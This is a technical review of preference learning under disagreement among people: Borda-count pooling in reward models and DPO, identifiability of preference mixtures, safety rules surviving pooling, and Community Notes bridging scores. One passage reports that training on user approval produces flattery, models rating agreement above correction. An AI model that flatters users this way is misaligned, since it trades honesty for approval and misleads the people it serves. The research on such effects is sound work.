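Two judgments per person show how much people disagree, but not which answer has the higher average reward. Suppose three quarters of people pick A 77% of the time and the remaining quarter pick it only 1% of the time. A again wins 58% of comparisons, but B's average reward is 0.24 higher because the minority's choices imply a very strong dislike of A. If everyone instead picks A 58% of the time, A wins just as often, but now its average reward is 0.32 higher than B's. Anonymous data therefore can't determine which answer has the higher average reward.

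Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many judgments each person has to make. They use the fact that a choice probability $p$ corresponds to a reward lead of

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}$$

With $d$ judgments of the same pair from one person, a developer can estimate the first $d$ terms of this series without bias. The remaining terms shrink exponentially as $d$ grows. The number of judgments needed per person to detect a difference of $\Delta$ in average reward therefore grows only in proportion to $\log(1/\Delta)$, and no method can improve on that rate. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that the developer knows how sharply choices respond to them.

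The first two terms are both multiples of $2p-1$, so a second judgment gives this estimator no new information about the average. In the example with 77% and 1%, the estimator would need about 27 judgments per person before its expected result favoured B. Aiyer and Shao cite a dataset from LM Arena with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user.

### What direct alignment recovers

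Direct alignment methods such as DPO have the same limits. Shirali and colleagues show that with unlimited anonymous data, DPO ranks answers by their Borda count, the chance that a random person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative, so the ranking depends on which alternatives the developer included.

One of their examples has two equally large groups and three answers. The first group gives the answers rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the second gives them 3, 9 and 4, so the averages are 4.5, 5 and 4. DPO prefers the second answer if the third makes up 2% of the answers in the dataset, but the first answer if the third makes up 4%. The researchers also estimated rewards from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. For 306 (20%) of these questions, changing how often each option appeared could change the Borda ranking.

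Knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person allows a partial correction. Shirali and colleagues use the estimated variance to adjust DPO's predicted choice probabilities. In a small simulation with three groups, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise answer, while the corrected version moved towards the answers with the highest average reward. But the variance formula treats the logistic curve as nearly straight, which is inaccurate when people disagree strongly. In the population split 60 to 40, the formula gives 2.7 for the variance of the reward lead, when the true value is 4.6.

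With much richer data, DPO can find the average exactly. Suppose the developer knows all the types of user, the types are equally common, and one person of each type judges every pair of answers. Shirali and colleagues keep only the pairs on which all types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

$$P(\text{all pick A} \mid \text{all agree}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u} \Delta r_u\Big)$$

where $\Delta r_u$ is A's lead for type $u$. If A leads by 3 for one type and trails by 1 for another, both types pick the same answer about 29% of the time, and in 88% of those cases they pick A. That is the probability for a total lead of 2, so the average lead is 1. The unanimous choices thus reveal an average, even though the two types want different things. Agreement in a sample of noisy choices shouldn't be mistaken for consensus.

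Discarding every disagreement wastes a lot of data. If ten types all chose at random, they would agree on about 0.2% of pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, the loss in any direct method that reliably finds the best policy for the average reward has to ignore the disagreements. Their alternative is to learn a separate reward model for each type and average the results, which uses all the data but requires more training and storage.

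They also tested the unanimous method on an 8-billion-parameter model with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The reward model matched the true average in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training, and the policy matched it in 71.7%, compared with 67.4%. The comparison favors the unanimous method because the researchers sampled each pair repeatedly until the three types agreed, so its training set required many more judgments.

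### Recovering hidden groups

Anonymous data can reveal more when people compare several answers to the same prompt. With two answers and two groups, there are three unknowns (each group's choice probability and the size of one group) but only one observed win rate. With $n$ answers, the two groups have $2n-1$ unknowns and $n(n-1)/2$ win rates. Four answers give too few win rates, 6 for 7 unknowns, but five answers give 10 win rates for 9 unknowns.

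Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, prove that five answers are enough. A mixture of two Bradley–Terry models is "generically identifiable", meaning that the win rates determine both groups' rewards and sizes except in special cases that have probability zero if the rewards are drawn at random. The groups have no labels, so the data can't show which should be called the first. In one special case, both groups have identical rewards, so the win rates can't determine their sizes. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) cites another exception, constructed explicitly by Zhao and Xia.

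The theorem requires exact win rates for all ten pairs, but preference datasets for chat models often have only one pair of answers per prompt. A reward model can link different prompts by applying the same scoring functions to all of them, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. The theorem also covers only two groups. By the same count, a mixture of five groups would need at least 11 answers to every prompt, and even then the equations might not have a unique solution.

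Asking people for more than a choice between two answers can help distinguish the preferences of different groups. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that two-way labels can mix up these preferences, and that richer feedback is needed to separate them. Zhang and colleagues prove that if people pick the best of three answers instead of the better of two, four answers are enough to identify two groups.

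These results concern unlimited data. With finite samples, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) recovered the parameters of simulated Bradley–Terry mixtures in most settings. Its method failed when noise dominated or when there were many groups with highly correlated scores. The second failure is a particular concern here because groups that share most of their values would have highly correlated scores.

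Knowing which user made each comparison makes the task much easier. In *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015) first count how often each item won and lost in a user's comparisons. They then group users with similar results and fit one Bradley–Terry model to each group. If there are about as many users as items, the number of comparisons needed from each user grows roughly with the square of the number of groups, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $n$ users, the guarantee allows $1/\log n$ of each group to be assigned to the wrong group, which is 14% for 1,000 users. It also assumes that the groups are equally large and that all members of a group have identical rewards.

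Even a mixture model that recovers the right groups gives only one complete reward for each group, so the developer still needs a rule for dividing each reward into shared and individual parts.

### How diverse the users must be

Differences between users can help a model learn to score detail and warmth separately. If everyone weighted both at 0.5, their choices would reveal only the sum of the two scores. A model could then overstate an answer's detail by one point and understate its warmth by one point without mispredicting any choice. The choices of a user who weighted detail at 0.3 and warmth at 0.8 would expose the error.

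Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, turns this idea into a theorem about regret, the reward users lose when the system recommends the answer it currently scores highest instead of their true favourite. Total regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs, if the users' weight vectors together cover every direction in which an error in the basis rewards could change somebody's best answer. A population meets this condition if its weight vectors span all the dimensions of the basis rewards. If the condition fails, according to the theorem, the regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

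The assumptions are fairly demanding:

- The set of users is finite, and the system knows who made each choice.
- Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to more than two answers.
- Each user's reward is exactly a weighted sum of the same basis rewards.
- The set of candidate models is closed and bounded, and rewards vary continuously.
- Every user has a single best answer to every prompt, which leads the next best by at least a fixed margin.

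The last assumption excludes the common case in which a user likes two answers equally. It also undermines half of the theorem. Kang measures diversity by the average of $(w_u \cdot g)^2$ over users, prompts and answers, where $g$ is the error in the basis rewards. Suppose the weights are almost correct but $g$ changes a user's best answer. To overcome the fixed margin, $g$ must change that user's reward for some answer by at least about half the margin. By continuity it also changes the reward for similar answers, so the average can't be zero. The average can't come arbitrarily close to zero either, because the set of candidate models is closed and bounded.

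The assumptions therefore guarantee the diversity condition, so the lower bound for populations that fail it never applies. The theorem shows that learning can be efficient under these assumptions, but not that diversity is an additional requirement. Kang's result for a fixed dataset is consistent with this, because its proof gets the fast rate without assuming diversity separately.

The example with equal weights shows why. The error in detail and warmth can't be detected from anyone's choices, but it also doesn't harm those users, because their total rewards stay the same. It would harm a new user with weights of (0.3, 0.8). Diversity is therefore a sensible requirement for a system that has to adapt to new people. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because it considers a fixed set of users.

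In Kang's main simulation, ten users had rewards built from ten basis rewards, and the regret levelled off well before the end of 400,000 rounds. The simulation did not compare this diverse population with a less diverse one. Success in the simulation also means only that the algorithm finds each user's best answers. Mixing the basis rewards, or moving any function between the shared and personal parts, would leave every recommendation unchanged.

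## Is the shared component a consensus or an average?

Developers who fit one reward to everyone's pooled comparisons are in effect applying a voting rule, the Borda count. DPO does the same. The result is a kind of average. In theory it keeps any preference everyone shares, though real reward models can lose even those.

### How pooling counts votes

An answer's Borda count is its average win rate against the answers in the dataset:

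$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers in exactly this order. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each answer any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the mathematics back to Ernst Zermelo and give a short derivation. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, a small change in one answer's reward no longer helps. Setting the derivative to zero gives

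$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big]$$

The left side is the answer's actual average win rate, and the right side is the rate the model predicts. The right side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

Suppose 55% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, the other 45% rank them in the order B, C, A, and the dataset compares each pair equally often.

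| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55.0% | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

B gets the highest reward, although most people prefer A to B. The fitted model predicts that A beats B 37% of the time, when the true figure is 55%. If the developer removes C from the dataset, A gets the highest reward, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Everyone prefers B to C, so C's only effect was to add comparisons that B always won.

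If A and B are equally common in the dataset, C needs to make up only slightly more than 10% of the answers for B to overtake A. In practice, a language model usually writes the candidate answers, and it may make the same point in many wordings. Halpern and colleagues warn that the number of paraphrases can then influence the rewards. Their remedy weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it, so that near-copies split one weight. The developer still has to decide how to measure closeness.

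Other rules avoid the dependence on C in this example. Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice before training. This ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, and A wins both of its contests. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to be preferred at least half the time against any rival policy, also selects A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that the Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other one head-to-head. But majority labeling and Nash learning both follow the majority here, selecting A even though 45% of people rank it last.

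### Average positions and compromises

When raters choose without error, an answer's Borda count is the average of the percentiles that raters give it, where a rater's percentile for an answer is the share of the dataset's answers they rank below it. The Borda count therefore averages positions rather than rewards, so a strong preference for one answer over another counts for more than a mild one only if other answers rank between the two.

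Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. For the low-income minority, the information may determine whether they can afford college. Mentioning the grant has the higher average benefit, but pooled training leads the chatbot to leave it out.

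The Borda order matches the order of average rewards if people's disagreement follows the same pattern for every answer. This condition fails when one answer divides people and another doesn't, which is when the difference between an average and a consensus matters.

Halpern and colleagues view the Borda count more favourably. It rewards broad support and penalises polarising answers, so it tends to select a compromise that no group strongly opposes. In the example with three answers, B is nobody's last choice. Critics usually object that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones. Shirali and colleagues give an example from a survey that asked Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. When the alternatives were sampled evenly, the Borda count put the third of four options first, although Republicans, Democrats and unaffiliated respondents each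 ranked it only second or third. The average reward was highest for the fourth option, "not at all likely".

The tendency to compromise is too unreliable to call the result a consensus. When a prompt has only two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote. In the earlier example of three groups, pooling selected the answer that 40% of people would rather not have over one that every group accepted.

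Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on harmlessness labels, helpfulness labels, and an equal mix of both. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the model trained on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the model trained on helpfulness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. Pooling the labels weakened the safety preference, which only half of them expressed. A developer can move the pooled result closer to one that everyone accepts.

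Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. If answers are ranked by the bottom of the range, each has to do well even by its harshest standard. In one version of the method, the failure rate fell from 32.1% to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. That version used the lowest 1% of the range, which gives very small groups something close to a veto.

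### When a shared rule survives pooling

In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (ICML 2026), Lin and Brown ask when pooling preserves a value that everyone shares. They study agents that act over several steps, such as simulated robots, and split each user's reward into a personal part, $r_{\text{user}}$, and a shared part, which is $-K$ if the agent's action is unsafe and zero otherwise. They acknowledge that other splits are possible, and they decide in advance that "shared" means safety.

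Their first theorem concerns the size of the penalty. Raters compare trajectories, which are sequences of $L$ steps. If

$$K > 2L \max |r_{\text{user}}|$$

then a single unsafe step outweighs anything a user could gain from their personal goals over the whole trajectory. Every user therefore prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one, and so does the pooled reward. The second step follows from the Borda count. If everyone prefers one trajectory to another, the preferred one does at least as well against every opponent, so its average win rate is higher. In the example above, no choice of comparisons could put C ahead of B.

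This is the best case for pooling, since it shows that an average can contain a real consensus. But the condition is demanding. In one of Lin and Brown's tasks, users' personal rewards are at most 1 per step and raters compare trajectories of 16 steps, so the theorem requires a penalty above 32. The experiments used 10 because larger penalties made it harder for the agents to explore. The learned reward still favoured safe behaviour, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, though the theorem doesn't explain this result.

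The theorem also assumes that the reward model can give any trajectory any score. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and colleagues for models without this freedom. When the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as it is in many of the methods that split rewards, training can reverse a preference that every rater holds. In a simplified example, suppose the only feature is length, and everyone ranks five answers from longest to shortest, except that they all put the shortest ahead of the second shortest. The longer answer wins in nine of the ten pairs, so the model learns to reward length and gets the tenth pair wrong. Real embeddings have thousands of features, which makes such failures less likely but doesn't rule them out.

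### When one group supplies most of the data

Lin and Brown's second theorem covers everything the users don't agree on. Suppose the dataset contains $n$ trajectories, and take all pairs that at least two groups rank in opposite orders. Let $m$ be the smallest number of trajectories that group $k$ places between the two members of any such pair. If the group's share of the data satisfies

$$p_k > \frac{n-1}{n+m}$$

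then the pooled reward ranks all trajectories exactly as group $k$ does.

With the three answers A, B and C, the first group places nothing between A and B, so $m = 0$ and the threshold is exactly two thirds. At 55%, the first group's preference doesn't prevail. At 70%, the pooled order is A, B, C, and the other 30% have no influence on it.

The threshold is never below one half and can be far higher. It is 99% when there are 100 trajectories and the disagreement is about two that the group ranks next to each other. The theorem therefore describes complete control, which is rare, but a group well below the threshold can still shift the ranking.

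To test this, Lin and Brown built datasets in which one group supplied ten times as much data as each of the others, or 91% of the comparisons in tasks with two groups and 77% in tasks with four. In one task, a simulated ball had to stay within boundaries. The dominant group wanted it to stand still and the others wanted it to move fast. The pooled reward scored safe movement above unsafe, as the first theorem predicts, but it also overrated slow movement.

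This matters when a developer wants to reuse the shared part. Lin and Brown consider a new task with its own reward $r_{\text{new}}$, which ignores safety. The obvious approach is to add the pooled reward $\hat r$ to it:

$$(1-\omega)\,r_{\text{new}} + \omega\,\hat r$$

The weight $\omega$ is hard to choose. If it is too low, the agent behaves unsafely. If it is too high, the agent also picks up the dominant group's target speed, which has nothing to do with the new task.

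### Combining skills instead of rewards

Lin and Brown's remedy combines behaviours instead of separating the two parts. An encoder turns a set of 16 comparisons from one user into a short code that represents what the user wants. A low-level policy learns to act according to each code, which gives the agent a range of skills. A high-level policy then chooses a code at every step to maximise the new task's reward. It receives no safety signal, but if each skill avoids unsafe actions, so does any sequence of skills.

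The experiments cover six simulated control tasks and two ways of learning the skills. Safe-VPL learns a reward for each code and then trains the policy on it, while Safe-CPL learns the policy directly from comparisons. In the table, a reward of 1 matches a method given the true safety rule, and a violation score of 1 matches a method that does not account for safety.

| Method | Reward, balanced data | Violations, balanced data | Reward, ten-to-one data | Violations, ten-to-one data |
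|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding rewards, average over ten values of $\omega$ | 1.07 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Safe-VPL | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Safe-CPL | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.04 |

Averaging over ten weights is a harsh way to judge the first method, because it includes weights a developer would reject. With $\omega = 0.5$ and balanced data, adding rewards scored 0.82 with violations of 0.05. But a developer needs some measure of safety to pick a good weight, and the exercise assumes that none is available.

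One baseline did better than both versions of the new method. It learned from comparisons in which raters judged only safety, and it reached a reward of 1.04 with violations of 0.01. If a developer can ask people about the shared value separately, doing so seems simpler.

A small language test had the same structure. A model had to choose between replies about birds, dogs or cats, and some replies included harmful text. Two simulated users, who supplied 80% and 20% of the data, ranked the animals in opposite orders but both rejected harmful replies. The model was then tested on new rankings that matched neither user's. When trained on the new ranking alone, it scored a reward of 0.95 but selected a harmful reply 24% of the time. When it composed skills instead, it scored 0.75 and never selected one. Half of the test pairs contained a harmful reply, so if harmful text was equally likely to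 appear in either reply, a model that never selected it could score at most 0.75.

In these experiments, formulas generated all the labels and every simulated user had the same penalty. The results therefore show that the method can carry over a shared rule present in the data, but not that people's choices contain one. When Lin and Brown flipped some labels at random, safety got worse while task performance hardly changed. They expect some users in a larger crowd to break the common rule.

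The guarantee weakens further if users agree on what is risky but tolerate different amounts of risk. The only limit they all accept is then the most permissive one. Switching between skills can exceed even this limit. Suppose one skill takes a small risk at the first step and another takes the same risk at the second. Each stays within a limit of one such risk, but switching from the first skill to the other after the first step takes both.

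### Whether people lean the same way

Lin and Brown assume a value on which everyone agrees. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) examines how often real judgments have this form, using ten public datasets and about 20,000 raters. The raters judged faces, artworks, photographs, jokes and smells rather than AI answers. But the paper's models closely resemble the ones that split rewards, because they give each item a position on shared axes and infer each person's weights from as few as 10 to 20 judgments.

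Higashi compared four models, each a generalization of the one before it. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual judgments for people who were not in the training data.

| Model | What can differ between people | Faces (1,682 people) | Artworks (about 550 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | Nothing | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| D1 | How much each axis matters, but not which end is better | 0.34 | 0.55 |
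| D2 | Also which end is better | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| D3 | Also a personal reaction to each item | 0.34 | – |

For faces, D1 was enough. People differ in how much weight they give to each quality, but they agree on which end of each axis is better. A model that learns its own axes can miss some reversals, so Higashi also estimated each rater's weights directly. In a dataset where 60 people each rated 5,500 faces, no rater's weights, taken together, pointed against the population's. In another dataset, 1.6% of the 2,501 raters had weights that did, too few to distinguish from chance.

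For artworks, by contrast, people varied most along an axis from abstract to figurative art. The population leaned towards figurative works, but 28% of raters leaned towards abstract ones. The weights formed a single hump centred only 0.62 standard deviations from zero, and a normal distribution centred there would put 27% of people on the abstract side, so the 28% were not a separate group. Mixtures of experts are designed to find distinct groups, which makes them poorly suited to this kind of variation.

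The 28% refers to one axis. On a stricter measure, which counts raters whose weights as a whole point against the population's, the figure was 9.6%. It was 3.1% among 129 university students in Japan and China who rated some of the same artworks. The smaller sample doesn't explain the difference, because random subsets of the original raters still differed from one another much more than the students did. Higashi can't say whether culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale was responsible. Students who went against the population on art were no more likely to do so on fashion or landscapes.

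This matters for methods whose shared component is a population mean. When people's weights on a quality all have the same sign, the mean reflects a real consensus about whether that quality is good, though it can still misrank particular answers for some users, as in the earlier example with detail and warmth. When some people's weights are positive and others' are negative, the mean shows only which way most people lean, and that direction was wrong for more than a quarter of the art raters.

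The mean also depends on who the raters are. A developer who hired the students would conclude that people largely agree about these artworks, but one who hired the original raters would not.

Higashi's study reanalyses existing data, and most of its hypotheses were formed after a first look at that data. Different people judged the faces and the art, so the contrast between the two may partly reflect who took part. Still, the direct check on weights doesn't need an elaborate model, and a developer could apply it to preference data for chat answers if each user supplied enough comparisons.

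### Several acceptable answers

A ranking can also understate agreement. When people find both answers in a comparison acceptable, they still have to pick one, and training then treats the other as worse. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963, so either year can be a correct answer. A reward that allows only one winner keeps one date and suppresses the other.

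The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts about local and often sensitive matters. Three of them saw each prompt with three answers and marked each answer as acceptable or not, so they could accept more than one. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three judges.

Picking one winner per prompt made the three answer positions look very unequal. The first answer won on 57 prompts, the second on 36 and the third on 14. But they had majority support on 79, 80 and 73 prompts, respectively. Some of this contrast may come from how ties were broken, since 44 prompts had no unique winner.

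The 79% figure is close to what chance would produce. The judges accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. On a stricter test, 21.5% of prompts had at least two answers that all three judges accepted, compared with about 18% expected by chance. With three judges per prompt, the study can't show that people agreed on particular answers much more than their overall acceptance rate would predict.

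Its point about measurement still holds. Judges accepted more than one answer 70% of the time, which a forced choice would have hidden. Chua and colleagues argue that forced choices can create the convergence that training assumes, because they always produce a winner. A developer who wants to know what every group accepts therefore has to ask judges which answers they accept.

### Does agreement confer authority?

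Even if every relevant group accepted a shared component, the developer would still have to decide whether the model should follow it. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that agreement alone is not enough. They would train AI systems for competence within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and would apply these limits even where most people prefer otherwise. Within these limits, values could vary, for example in how a model weighs individual ambition against duty to family.

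One of their arguments is that people often reward what they don't endorse. Users say they want honest answers but tend to rate agreement above correction, so training on approval produces flattery. Their other argument is that many widely held values are harmful. They cite estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and surveys in which large majorities in many countries reject homosexuality. A system that reproduced the values of local majorities would have to endorse these views.

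The opposing case is that a floor chosen by researchers lacks legitimacy, because people who have to live with a rule have a claim to take part in making it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that everyone affected negotiate the standards for an AI system, so that the standards' authority comes from a fair process rather than from a tally of preferences or an expert's list. Critics also argue that accuracy, honesty and the rule of law, as Kazeev and Phan define them, form a Western package that only appears neutral.

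Kazeev and Phan reply that a fair process can still produce bad norms, as majorities often have. They add that pooled preferences have little democratic standing, because they come from whichever raters a company paid. On the charge of cultural bias, they concede that their choice belongs to a tradition. But they argue that each part of the floor can be tested against something other than opinion, since facts can refute a claim and outcomes can show that advice was bad.

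That defence is strongest for facts. If every group shares a false belief about vaccination, their agreement doesn't make it true. The defence is weaker for ranking accuracy or lawfulness above other values, since no measurement can settle that ranking. Kazeev and Phan accept that how strictly a model applies the floor will depend on what its users and institutions tolerate.

Their examples are also stronger objections to averages and majorities than to consensus in the strict sense. Hostility to gay people can't be a consensus if gay people are among the relevant groups. But equal treatment isn't a consensus either while large groups reject it, so under a strict test the shared component would contain no position on the subject. Someone would still have to decide how the model responds when a user asks about it.

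## Can agreement between opposed groups be measured directly?

An average can hide a large minority's objections, and checking every group separately requires a list of groups. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, instead requires approval from people who usually disagree with each other before it shows a note to everyone. Volunteers write these short notes to add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Community Notes is the largest deployed system that separates agreement from viewpoint.

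*Rescuing Counterspeech* (Peng and Grimmelmann, 2024) explains why a note needs support from both sides. A note liked only by people who believe a false claim probably doesn't correct it, and one liked only by people who already reject the claim probably won't change any believer's mind. A note that both groups like is more likely to correct the claim in a way believers accept.

### How the system separates helpfulness from viewpoint

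The system codes the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. At its core, as Li, De and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, is a model that predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives note $n$:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

- $\mu$ absorbs the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- $i_u$ absorbs how generous this rater is.
- $f_u \cdot f_n$ absorbs viewpoint. Each rater and each note has a position on one axis, and the product is positive when they are on the same side of zero.
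- $i_n$ is what remains, the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint. This is its bridging score.

The model infers raters' positions from their votes alone, without data on their politics, by placing people close together when they rate the same notes alike. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) notes that the resulting axis lines up closely with the political left and right.

X shows a note only when $i_n$ reaches about 0.40. The core model also requires $f_n$ to be between −0.5 and 0.5, and X applies further checks.

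Suppose $\mu = 0.3$ and every $i_u$ is zero. 90% of raters are at +0.5 on the axis, and the other 10% are at −0.5.

| | $i_n$ | $f_n$ | Rating from raters at +0.5 | Rating from raters at −0.5 | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.45 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Note B | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.72 |

The raw averages are almost the same, but only note A passes. Note B's average is that high only because one side is larger, and it would fall to 0.40 if the two sides were the same size.

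The fit minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on each term. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept ($\mu$, $i_u$ and $i_n$) and 0.03 times the square of each position, so the fit attributes support to viewpoint where possible. Suppose only raters at +0.5 rate a note, and all of them call it helpful. Their ratings exceed $\mu$ by 0.7, and $i_n$ and $0.5 f_n$ must together account for this excess. If the raters' positions are fixed and there are many ratings, the penalty is lowest when $i_n = 0.31$ and $f_n = 0.78$. The note therefore stays below the threshold despite unanimous support from one side.

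### Where the middle of the axis lies

The formula also splits ratings into shared and personal parts, and the predictions don't fully determine that split. Subtracting 0.4 from every rater's position and adding $0.4 f_n$ to every note's intercept changes no predicted rating. In the example, this moves the zero point to the average rater and puts the two sides at +0.1 and −0.9. Note B's bridging score rises from 0.10 to 0.42, above the threshold, so only the limit on $f_n$ still keeps the note off the site.

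The penalties have to determine where zero lies on the viewpoint scale. Unlike Reward Basis Decomposition, Community Notes penalises the shared term more heavily than the viewpoint term, which makes a majority's taste less likely to be counted as general appeal. But nothing guarantees that zero falls midway between the two sides.

Even when it does, the bridging score is an average that weights both sides equally, so a note can score well without being accepted by each side. With the numbers above, a note with $i_n = 0.40$ and $f_n = 0.49$ passes both tests. Raters at +0.5 would give it about 0.95 and raters at −0.5 about 0.46, slightly less than "somewhat helpful". The score still comes closer to consensus than a raw average does.

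### Good notes with too few ratings

The penalty on $i_n$ also holds back notes that few people have rated. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, works out the effect. If $\bar r$ is the average amount by which a note's $k$ ratings exceed what the other terms predict, then

$$i_n = \bar r \cdot \frac{k}{k + 8.97}$$

It is as if every note started with nine extra ratings that showed no helpfulness. To reach 0.40, a note with 50 ratings needs an $\bar r$ of 0.47, and a note with 10 ratings needs 0.76. If note A's ratings averaged 0.45, it would need 72 ratings to pass.

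This caution is useful because a handful of ratings can be a fluke or the work of a few coordinated accounts, but it also holds back many notes. Laprevotte rebuilt the core model and examined 529,847 notes that were still waiting for ratings and had passed every other test in that model. About a third (33.7%) would pass if they received more ratings like those they already had, but many will never get them. Among the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 69% had received no ratings from qualified raters after their third day.

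An additional helpful rating can lower a note's score. For a note near the threshold, this happens when the rating exceeds the model's prediction from the other terms by less than 0.40, because that lowers the average difference.

Laprevotte instead proposes a rule that publishes a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for five notes that X had already published. The measures include the support, the opposition and the number of raters on each side. The rule also has some safeguards. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule published 105,019, compared with X's 91,670. For notes that both published, the rule was a median of 0.9 hours faster.

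X sometimes asks users to rate randomly chosen notes, which provides a check on quality. Of these ratings, 85.8% were favourable for notes that only the new rule published, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X published and 90.8% for all of X's published notes. The additional notes were therefore good, but slightly below X's usual standard. The new rule also makes it easier for a few accounts to promote a note.

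Small language communities are especially short of ratings. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, against 37 for all notes, and that X published 7.8% of them, against 10.9% overall. Adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek publication rate was 11.7%. The shortage of raters therefore accounts for the gap, and recruiting more raters would close it.

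### Agreement that doesn't last

A note can lose its helpful status after passing the threshold, because users keep rating it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed between December 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear, and notes on science and the economy were less likely to.

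Displaying a note raised the number of ratings by 39%, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. Chuai and colleagues found that, after display, raters whose past votes resembled those of the note's author became more favourable to the note, while raters whose past votes were opposed to the author's became less favourable. Both shifts were larger for notes that later disappeared.

The researchers also reran the scoring without the opposed raters' votes, and the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose most. They conclude that polarised voting explains the disappearances more than poor quality does. The rerun only weakly supports this, because removing people who tend to vote against a note will raise its score whatever their reasons. Chance could also explain some of the disappearances. X displays a note once its score crosses a threshold, and some notes cross it partly by luck, because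 their early raters agree when the wider population does not. Further ratings then bring their scores back down.

X now locks a note's status two weeks after its creation. A developer who froze a shared component after a first round of ratings would likewise be assuming that early agreement will last.

### A second kind of disagreement

The model has only one viewpoint axis, but people can disagree in more than one way. Suppose half the raters on the left and half on the right trust public health agencies. A note that cites such an agency gets 0.85 from the raters who trust it and 0.05 from the others. Both political sides average 0.45, so with $\mu = 0.3$ a left–right model gives the note a position of zero and a bridging score of 0.15. The model would score this sharply divisive note the same as one that every rater gave 0.45.

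Andreou and Sirivianos looked for a second axis by refitting the model to X's public data. Their main fit used 212.9 million ratings. To test how many axes the data support, they used a later, smaller release and predicted ratings held out of training. The typical error was 0.377 with no viewpoint axis, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three, so the second axis is clearly useful and the third adds almost nothing. When they shuffled the ratings, two axes gave no improvement over none.

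They also checked that the second axis reflects more than a note's subject. They estimated raters' positions from notes on eight topics and used them to predict ratings of notes on two others, COVID and Ukraine. The second axis lowered the prediction error by 0.064 for COVID and 0.070 for Ukraine, more than the first axis did.

The researchers call this axis trust in institutions because notes on COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it. That label is their interpretation, since they didn't measure anyone's trust. The second axis in the cross-topic test matched both axes of the main fit weakly and about equally, so it may not be the same axis. Part of it may also reflect region or language.

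Divisiveness on the second axis is strongly linked to publication. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those least divisive on the second axis and 11.7% of those most divisive on it.

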